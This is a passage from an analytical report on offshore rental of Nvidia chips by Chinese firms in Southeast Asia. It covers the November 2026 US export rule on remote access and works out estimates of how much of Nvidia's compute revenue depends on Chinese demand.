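These totals also have to fit within the region's data-centre capacity. If China-linked sites devote 37% of their capacity to rented AI servers, as in the middle column, they would need between 0.9 and 1.7 gigawatts in total. If those sites make up 32% of the market, the four countries would have 2.8 to 5.2 gigawatts of live capacity between them. If the real total is lower, either the linked sites are fuller and use a larger share of their capacity for AI than the middle column assumes, or the national estimates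 are too high.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology expects the Southeast Asian market for computing services to exceed $10 billion in 2026, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026). At an assumed $2 an hour per chip, $10 billion would rent roughly 570,000 H100s for a year. But the market also includes local customers and services that don't use AI chips, so only part of it is Chinese rental.

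### ByteDance, Alibaba and Moonshot

ByteDance planned to use $2.5 billion of Blackwell servers in Malaysia. At $37,500 per B200, that would buy at most about 67,000 chips, or 167,000 H100e, and fewer if the $2.5 billion also covered networking and cooling. The maximum would equal between a quarter and a half of the regional estimates above. Because this capacity was only planned, it should be counted separately from capacity already running.

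Larger sums connected with ByteDance are harder to convert into amounts of AI hardware. Yicai Global reports that Thailand approved a TikTok infrastructure project worth 842 billion baht ($24.8 billion) in 2026, but TikTok needs storage and ordinary servers as well as AI chips. Fifteen Chinese banks also pledged $18.9 billion to a ByteDance loan, reportedly for data centres in Southeast Asia. Garcia Herrero puts their share at 64% of the loan, which implies a total of about $29.5 billion. Part of the loan could pay for the Thai project or the use of the Malaysian servers, so adding the three figures could double-count spending.

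Alibaba has trained AI models abroad, and a count of rented chips on a single date can miss this kind of use. A developer might rent 10,000 H100s for three months, train a model, then copy it to China and run it on other chips. A count six months later would not include the rented chips, although the company would still have the model. Chip-hours would measure this use better than the number of chips, but only operators and tenants have those records.

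The *Times* also found that Alibaba had co-founded an AI laboratory linked to the Chinese military, where researchers worked on automating cyberattacks and simulating war games, according to Faisal. This illustrates why the older exception for military use was difficult to apply, since an operator may not know what a tenant's models are for. Alibaba's link to the laboratory does not establish that it used rented chips for military work.

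The US government has made an allegation about chips in Thailand used by Moonshot, a Chinese AI laboratory. The legal position depends partly on whether Moonshot rented the chips or took delivery of them. Even if the allegation is true, one laboratory's use is weak evidence of the total volume in Thailand.

### American money in Chinese-linked sites

Nearly half of the China-linked projects had some American financing, according to Madata.GR's *ΗΠΑ* (2026), a Greek summary of the *Times* investigation. By the end of September 2026, US banks, hedge funds and pension managers had put almost $7.5 billion into China-linked companies that build, supply or operate data centres in the region. The total may be much larger because many private deals are not disclosed.

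Dividing the $7.5 billion by the price of a server would not give a number of chips, because an investor may buy shares in a company that also has American customers, or lend money for land and electrical equipment. Bridge Data Centres, which the US investment firm Bain Capital helped establish, opened a Malaysian facility for ByteDance in 2022 and raised about $2.8 billion from international banks in 2025. The Information's *How JPMorgan, Citi Missed Megaspeed Risks* identifies JPMorgan and Citigroup among the lenders.

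The business operated openly. Some recipients of the investment advertised their Chinese partnerships, and the funding was legal. Garcia Herrero ties the two biggest China-linked operators, Bridge and DayOne, to China mainly through ByteDance. Bridge and DayOne together hold 35% of the capacity of the region's ten largest operators. A test based on ownership alone could miss Bridge, because its link to China is through its customers.

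### The rule of 19 November 2026

The rule that ended general permission for large-scale rental took effect on 19 November 2026. Officials at the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The text calls AI "super intelligence", following an executive order that changed the government's terminology.

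The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets out two new licence requirements. One covers chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the bureau considers to have a higher risk of diversion. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from it if certain reporting requirements are met.

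The other requirement depends on who uses the chips and applies to data centres anywhere abroad. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide significant computing power, directly or indirectly, to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS will judge applications case by case. The American exemption does not remove this requirement.

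The threshold for significant computing power is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s, or 300 B200s.

A data centre needs about one megawatt to run 760 H100s, a tenth of the size that BIS singled out for extra checks in 2025. The Indosat racks would be more than seven times the limit. Garcia Herrero concludes that the limit covers almost any AI data centre, and these figures support that if most of the site serves Chinese firms.

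The following examples show how the two requirements work together for new chips. They leave aside other restrictions, such as those on military use.

| Operator and site | Tenant | Licence under the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| US company in Malaysia | Japanese company | No, subject to reporting |
| Malaysian company in Malaysia | Japanese company | Yes, because of the destination |
| US company in Malaysia | Chinese company using 2,000 H100s | Yes, because of the user |
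| Japanese company in Japan | Chinese company using 500 H100s | No |
| Japanese company in Japan | Chinese company using 2,000 H100s | Yes, because of the user |

An operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a tenant's chips between connected buildings. Morrison Foerster says BIS adds together "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources and workloads over a network. A company could still rent 750 H100s at each of several unconnected sites. It could use them to answer users' questions, but training a large model across the sites would be difficult because the chips need to exchange data quickly.

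The rule also covers changes after delivery. If a Malaysian operator replaces its Korean customers with Chinese ones, for example, it needs a licence once it passes the threshold. Operators that already served Chinese companies at this scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, or they face restrictions on future supplies.

Commercial recommender systems, such as the software that selects videos for TikTok users, are exempt from the user-based requirement. This could matter a great deal for ByteDance, which runs such a system and also develops AI models. The same chips can do both jobs, so officials would need evidence of what the chips are used for to check an exemption. Even if ByteDance's remaining capacity after February were large, researchers could not conclude from that alone that the company had kept access for training.

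### Nvidia pauses shipments

An unnamed industry insider told Yicai on 28 November that Nvidia had told partners including Dell and Supermicro it would temporarily suspend server shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. The *Times* later reported that Nvidia had halted some sales to those countries. Both reports describe a pause, but they differ on whether it was complete. The rule itself requires licences but does not ban all shipments.

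The pause affects new servers, but chips already installed can keep running, so Malaysia's imports may fall before Chinese rental does. Some of the fall in imports would come from buyers with no Chinese customers, who now need licences too.

Lenders have become more cautious. When a company with a Malaysian data centre and many Chinese clients tried to extend its loans, its lenders delayed the process to carry out more checks, according to Yicai. Shares in several publicly traded data-centre companies, including Bitdeer, have lost more than half their value since the end of September, according to Faisal. The rule cannot explain the whole fall, since the period began seven weeks before the rule took effect.

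Wong (2026), in *Southeast Asia's AI data center bets turning into stranded assets*, is pessimistic about these investments. It is too early to know how many sites will stand empty, since some operators could obtain licences and others could find new tenants. American cloud companies have an advantage because they can bring chips into the region without the destination licence.

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors in November that the restrictions would limit the advanced computing power available to Chinese companies and slow their next AI models. Southeast Asia supplies about 15% of China's total computing capacity, based on the Institute for Progress's share and Garcia Herrero's regional split. That is the most capacity China could lose in the region, and licences, exemptions and smaller rentals would reduce the loss.

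Replacing the capacity with Chinese chips would be difficult. According to Garcia Herrero, two leading chips, from Huawei and Cambricon, perform 55% to 75% below an H100. Matching one H100 would therefore take 2.2 to 4 of them, and replacing 360,000 to 660,000 H100e would take roughly 800,000 to 2.6 million. Developers could also look for data centres outside the five countries, although the user-based requirement would still apply there. Deals in Japan are already under review, and ByteDance's data centres in Finland may fall within the rule.

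The policy could still change. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, and Garcia Herrero expects much to depend on talks before the US-China trade truce ends on 10 January.

### The first records of who rents

Licence applications could give the US government its first systematic evidence of offshore rental. To apply the threshold, an operator has to know how much processing performance it supplies to Chinese companies. That figure converts directly into H100e, so nobody would have to guess how full the building is or how much of it holds AI chips.

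The applications due by February would be especially useful because they cover existing services. If most operators applied, BIS could add up the declared capacity and compare it with the estimates of 360,000 and 660,000 H100e. It would also need to identify linked sites and tenants that appear under more than one name.

The total would still be incomplete, because operators would have no reason to apply if they ended their Chinese contracts before the deadline, stayed below the threshold or served only exempt recommender systems. It could also leave out any Chinese company that conceals its identity by using a Singapore intermediary. Few applications might mean that Chinese firms had rented less than researchers thought, or that they had left before anyone counted them.

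Exporters, foundries and data centres must also investigate their customers, including whether they have indirect Chinese owners. These checks should produce records of who owns the servers and who rents them. The reports required for exempt American companies could provide missing data on how many chips go to US-owned sites in the five countries.

Outsiders may see little of this, since BIS normally keeps licence applications confidential. Publishing totals by country and quarter would let researchers test their estimates without exposing individual companies. Malaysia could produce separate evidence. *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* (박, 2026) reports that the Malaysian government said on 12 November that it was considering a law to oversee data centres and their use of high-performance chips. If the law required operators to report their hardware and tenants, Malaysian officials could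 check the declarations that the same operators make to Washington.

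## What share of Nvidia's computing revenue depends on China?

Published estimates range from zero to 40%, largely because they measure different things. Some count only Nvidia's own sales into China, while others add smuggled chips and chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. Counting all three, with a middle estimate for each, gives a share of about 13% of Nvidia's compute revenue for fiscal 2026 (the year to 25 January 2026), or $21 billion, with a range of 8% to 25%.

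### The rival figures

Jensen Huang's figure of zero is Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for advanced chips, whereas the other figures are China's share of Nvidia's business. Huang repeated the figure in an interview on 30 April 2026, saying the share had "dropped to zero", according to a letter from Senator Warren published by the Senate Banking Committee. Nvidia has a commercial interest in the claim, because investors who believe that China contributes nothing will see any reopening of the market as a gain.

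Nvidia's direct sales of H20s to China made up 2.9% of its compute revenue for fiscal 2026 as a whole. It sold $4.6 billion of the chips in the first quarter, before they needed a licence. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) reports about $60 million more in H20 sales under licences granted in August 2025.

Culper Research, which has bet against Nvidia's shares, estimated in May 2026 that China drove "over 20%" of Nvidia's compute revenue in fiscal 2026. Its summary, reproduced by Hedge Fund Alpha, cites trade records, company filings and interviews, but doesn't show how Culper reached 20%. An unnamed former Nvidia director told Culper that 20% to 40% of the data-centre business remained Chinese after April 2025, and that the share was closer to 40%. Warren's letter repeats the 20% as an allegation, so it is not independent support.

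Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank DA Davidson, said in May 2025 that Chinese entities end up using "at least" 25% of Nvidia's chips (Ramer, 2025, *NVDA Stock Is Priced for Perfection, Investment Bank Analyst Suggests*). Culper quotes him as putting the Chinese share of revenue at up to 40%. That appears to be the top of a wide range, since a DA Davidson note on the H20 licence rule gave 10% to 40% of total revenue, according to TipRanks. Neither account explains the bank's method. Luria rated the shares neutral, so he was not advising investors to buy or sell.

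China's share of Nvidia's chips can be much larger than its share of Nvidia's revenue. If a quarter of the chips were H20s for China at $12,300 each and the rest were B200s that brought in $30,000 each, China would account for only 12% of the revenue.

Wells Fargo analyst Aaron Rakers reminded clients in March 2026 that Nvidia had put China at 20% to 25% of its data-centre revenue, according to Tiger Brokers' *NVIDIA CEO Confirms Return of Chinese Orders*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia* reports that Nvidia was already using that range in 2023. The first US controls were in force by then and Nvidia was selling China modified chips such as the H800, although the range is often described as the share before the restrictions. It therefore mostly reflects lawful sales and does not measure hidden demand after April 2025.

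Rakers is optimistic about Nvidia. He rates the stock overweight and raised his price target to $315 in May 2026, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *Wells Fargo raises Nvidia stock price target ahead of earnings*. He mentioned the old share while arguing that China could add over $25 billion a year to Nvidia's revenue.

In *Reading the Culper Research Short Report on NVIDIA*, a blog post for a company that sells investigation software, Maher plots all these figures on one chart and warns that their definitions differ. The table applies each percentage to the matching line in Nvidia's fiscal 2026 accounts, although only Culper's figure was meant for that year.

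| Figure | Share of what | Fiscal 2026 total | Chinese part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culper, over 20% | Compute revenue | $162.4 billion | Over $32.5 billion |
| Wells Fargo, 20% to 25% | Data-centre revenue | $193.7 billion | $38.7 to $48.4 billion |
| Luria, up to 40% | Total revenue | $215.9 billion | Up to $86.4 billion |

Luria's 25% is missing from the table because converting a share of chips into dollars requires the price of each model.

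### Estimates for the year before the H20 ban

Estimates also varied widely when Nvidia could still sell the H20 freely. In February 2025, Fortune (2025) put China at about 15% of Nvidia's total revenue. In April, analysts at the investment firm Wedbush put it at slightly over 10% (Botros, 2025). Nvidia's accounts for fiscal 2025 show 13% by billing address and 19% by customer headquarters.

If Luria's 25% applied to revenue, it would be $32.6 billion for that year, $7.6 billion more than Nvidia earned from customers headquartered in China. Smuggling could account for nearly half the difference. Epoch AI estimates that 169,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, which implies about $3.4 billion for Nvidia if servers sold for $25,000 per chip and Nvidia received 80% of that. Sales of servers for offshore rental could plausibly account for the rest. A 40% share would require $27 billion beyond sales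 to customers headquartered in China, which is much harder to explain.

Luria's 25% is therefore a reasonable estimate for the period before the ban, but it does not support Culper's figure, because much of the revenue it includes came from lawful sales that ended in April 2025.

### Does Culper's figure include the H20?

It is unclear whether Culper's 20% includes lawful H20 sales. Culper attributes the figure to "illegal GPU diversion and Southeast Asian intermediaries" and uses it to rebut Nvidia's claim about the period after April 2025, both of which suggest that it excludes those sales. But the percentage is for the whole fiscal year, which includes the quarter in which Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s.

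A third possibility is that the 20% describes only the nine months after the ban. Nvidia reported compute revenue of $60.4 billion for the quarter to April 2026, 77% more than in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, so that earlier quarter's revenue was about $34.1 billion. That leaves $128.2 billion for the other three quarters of fiscal 2026.

| Reading of "20%" | Chinese revenue needed | Needed from smuggling and rental |
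|---|---|---|
| Whole year, H20 included | $32.5 billion | $27.8 billion |
| Whole year, H20 excluded | $32.5 billion | $32.5 billion |
| After the first quarter only | $25.6 billion | $25.6 billion |

Press reports of H20 demand could also lead readers to overstate lawful sales. *Chinese tech giants boosted Nvidia GPU purchases by 4x to 6x* (Shilov, 2025) relays a report that Chinese companies spent over $16 billion on H20s in early 2025. Most of that figure is probably orders. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter to April, could not ship another $2.5 billion, and expected to lose about $8 billion in H20 sales the next quarter, for a total of $15.1 billion. Counting the whole $16 billion as revenue would raise China's share of compute revenue by seven percentage points.

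### Writing the share as a fraction

No source has published the calculation that follows. It combines their figures with some assumptions, which anyone can change:

Share = (D + S + O + R − X) ÷ C

Each term is Nvidia revenue from processors and systems sold in fiscal 2026:

- D is direct sales into China.
- S is smuggled chips.
- O is chips owned abroad by China-linked firms.
- R is chips that Chinese organisations rent abroad.
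- X removes chips that appear under more than one heading.
- C is compute revenue, $162.4 billion.

D is about $4.7 billion, the sum of H20 sales before and after the licence rule. The $19.7 billion that Nvidia earned from customers headquartered in China includes products outside compute revenue, so dividing it by compute revenue would give a misleading 12%.

Nobody has published an estimate of O for any year. The headquarters test in US law should keep lawful purchases abroad by Chinese companies close to zero. Companies whose only tie to China is their shareholders or lenders can buy more freely, but R already includes any of their chips that Chinese organisations rent. Chips they rent to non-Chinese firms don't count, because this calculation classifies chips by end user. It therefore adds nothing for O, though classifying chips by ownership or finance would require a separate estimate.

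Megaspeed illustrates how much double counting can inflate estimates. *MegaSpeed*, by Nanos, Nishball and Patel, names Alibaba as the company's primary customer, and company filings suggest that Alibaba also financed Megaspeed's servers. If Alibaba financed all 136,000 of Megaspeed's recorded chips, smugglers took 50,000 of them to China and Alibaba rents the other 86,000, then adding the financed, smuggled and rented chips would give 272,000, twice the real number.

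### Smuggled chips: about $7 billion for Nvidia

The table uses Epoch AI's median estimate of the number of chips smuggled in 2025 and the two ends of its 90% interval. The price is $31,250 a chip, the average in the alleged Supermicro scheme ($2.5 billion for about 80,000 chips). This price suits the 2025 estimate because both are based on the assumption that about half the chips were B200s or similar.

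| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 110,000 | 280,000 | 751,000 |
| Server value | $3.4 billion | $8.8 billion | $23.5 billion |
| Nvidia revenue at 80% | $2.8 billion | $7.0 billion | $18.8 billion |
| Share of compute revenue | 1.7% | 4.3% | 11.6% |

The server maker's price is the right one to use because Nvidia does not receive the smugglers' mark-up. If Nvidia received 60% of the server price instead of the assumed 80%, the middle figure would fall to $5.3 billion. Some of Nvidia's share may also be networking revenue, which would lower the computing figure further.

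The periods match well, since fiscal 2026 began and ended less than four weeks after calendar 2025. But some of the chips smuggled in early 2025 may be ones Nvidia sold in the previous fiscal year, and some it sold late in fiscal 2026 may have reached China after Epoch's period ended.

### Rented chips: about $10 billion

Estimates of offshore rental count all the chips that Chinese firms are renting at a given time, including chips that Nvidia sold in earlier years. These estimates must be converted into one year's revenue before they can be used to calculate the share of Nvidia's computing revenue that depends on China.

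The low case uses 540,000 H100e abroad, derived from the Institute for Progress's share for 2026. The middle case uses 990,000, derived from ChinaTalk's figures for the end of 2025, and the high case uses 1.8 million, the top of ChinaTalk's range. Splitting power evenly between H100s and B200s gives a server price of about $18,500 per H100e. Global AI capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year, so roughly 70% of the chips in use at the end of a year are less than a year old. The calculation assumes the same is true of rented chips.

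| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 540,000 H100e | 990,000 H100e | 1.8 million H100e |
| Server value | $10.0 billion | $18.3 billion | $33.3 billion |
| Nvidia revenue at 80% | $8.0 billion | $14.7 billion | $26.6 billion |
| Sold in fiscal 2026, at 70% | $5.6 billion | $10.3 billion | $18.6 billion |

The last step is the least certain. If Chinese firms' rented capacity grew faster than the world total, more than 70% of it would be new. If all of it were new, the middle figure would be $14.7 billion. But recent purchases probably included more B200s, which cost only about $15,000 per H100e. If all the new chips were B200s, the middle figure would be $8.3 billion. The estimates may also include chips from other manufacturers, which bring Nvidia no revenue.

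### Between 3% and 25%, depending on the definition

The smuggling and rental estimates may both include some of Megaspeed's chips. Epoch estimates that between zero and 50,000 of them were diverted, so to avoid double counting, the low case subtracts none, the middle case 25,000 and the high case 50,000. The correction is at most $1.4 billion, based on Megaspeed's average import price of $33,800 a chip, with 80% of that going to Nvidia.

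| Nvidia revenue, $ billions | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sales | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Smuggled chips | 2.8 | 7.0 | 18.8 |
| Rented chips | 5.6 | 10.3 | 18.6 |
| Overlap | 0 | −0.7 | −1.4 |
| Total | 13.1 | 21.3 | 40.7 |

The share depends first on which of these rows count as Chinese, and then on which estimate of each row is right:

| What counts as Chinese | Low | Middle | High |
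|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's own sales into China | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| All chips that end up in China | 5% | 7% | 14% |
| All chips that Chinese organisations use, anywhere | 8% | 13% | 25% |

The middle row is the most useful for an official who wants to know whether export controls keep chips out of China, and the bottom row for an investor who wants to know how much revenue comes from Chinese demand.

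The low and high totals are not a 90% interval. The high case assumes that smuggling and rental are both at the top of their ranges, which is less likely than either one alone. The two flows can also substitute for each other.

The share also depends on the choice of denominator. The middle total of $21.3 billion is 13% of compute revenue, 11% of data-centre revenue and 10% of total revenue.

### What would have to be true for 20%?

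If Culper included lawful H20 sales, a 20% share would be $32.5 billion. Direct sales and the middle estimate for smuggling add up to $11.7 billion, so chips that Chinese firms rent abroad would have to account for the other $20.8 billion, twice the middle estimate for rental.

For Nvidia to receive $20.8 billion, buyers would have to spend about $26 billion on servers in one year. That is about ten times the size of ByteDance's planned $2.5 billion deal for Blackwell servers in Malaysia, one of the largest known. The servers would hold nearly 700,000 B200s and draw more than 1.2 gigawatts. They would provide 1.7 million H100e, close to the top of ChinaTalk's range for all the chips, old and new, that Chinese firms rent abroad.

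If Culper left out the H20, rental would have to supply $25.5 billion, or 2.5 times the middle estimate. If the 20% covers only the months after the first quarter, rental would have to supply about $18.6 billion, still 1.8 times the middle estimate for a full year.

The estimated share comes closer to Culper's figure if smuggling was much larger than Epoch's median. With smuggling at the top of Epoch's interval and rental at its middle estimate, the total is $32.4 billion, almost exactly 20% of Nvidia's computing revenue. With smuggling at its median and rental at the top of its range, the share is 18%. A share of 20% is therefore possible only if at least one of the two flows was near the top of its published range.

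The deals that Culper describes don't add up to 20% on their own. Its summary and Maher's account of the full report include these amounts of hardware:

| Deal or importer | Value |
|---|---|
| Speedmatrix's imports | $4.6 billion |
| The alleged Supermicro scheme | $2.5 billion |
| Blackwell servers for ByteDance in Malaysia | $2.5 billion |
| Novagate's imports | $0.3 billion |
| Aivres's servers for INF Tech, through Indosat | $0.1 billion |
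| Total | $10.0 billion |

Nvidia's part would be about $8.0 billion. Adding lawful H20 sales brings the total to $12.7 billion, or 8% of compute revenue. This total is too high for fiscal 2026, because Supermicro sold some of the servers in 2024 and the ByteDance deal became public only in March 2026. Adding the full $4.3 billion cost of YTL's data centre, including its buildings, would raise the share to 10%. The other half of Culper's 20% figure must come from deals Culper does not name or from extrapolation.

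### Could Nvidia's accounts rule it out?

Nvidia estimates in its annual report that 76% of its data-centre revenue from companies headquartered in Taiwan was for end customers in the United States and Europe. Its total revenue from those companies was $42.3 billion, so at most $10.2 billion of the data-centre revenue was for end customers elsewhere.

Suppose all of that $10.2 billion served Chinese demand, along with the $4.3 billion from customers outside the United States, Taiwan and China. A 20% share would still require $18.0 billion from customers with headquarters in the United States or China. Those customers brought in $169.3 billion, so about 11% of their purchases would have to be for Chinese users.

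Nothing in the accounts rules that out. Aivres and Supermicro are both headquartered in California, and Aivres alone supplied $4.0 billion of Speedmatrix's imports. The constraint is also weaker than it appears, because an end customer based in the United States may rent its chips to a Chinese company. Nvidia could narrow the range considerably by publishing its estimate of end customers' locations for all its data-centre revenue, as it already does in part for Taiwan.

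### Would Nvidia lose the revenue without Chinese demand?

Nvidia can earn revenue from Chinese demand without depending on it, because if Chinese tenants disappeared while other customers were waiting for chips, Nvidia could sell the same chips to those customers. Maher lists this among the main objections to Culper's argument.

Culper said in May 2026 that Chinese policy was cutting off the remaining demand and that Nvidia faced "a massive air gap" in that year's estimates. Maher reports that Culper put the revenue at risk in fiscal 2027 at more than $30 billion, or about $7.5 billion a quarter.

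The following results showed no such gap. Nvidia (2026) reported revenue of $96.2 billion for the quarter to July 2026, 18% more than in the previous quarter. The increase of $14.6 billion was nearly twice the quarterly loss that Culper's figure implies. Other customers may have replaced Chinese ones, or Chinese demand may have held up. The growth suggests that Nvidia depended on China less than a 20% share would imply, but it doesn't show that Culper's share for fiscal 2026 was wrong, because growth on that scale could hide a large fall in Chinese demand.

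Wells Fargo forecasts an extra $25 billion a year, but part of that would replace money Nvidia already earns from Chinese demand through other companies, because licensed sales would probably displace some rental and smuggling. Those indirect sales came to $16.6 billion in fiscal 2026 on the middle estimates.
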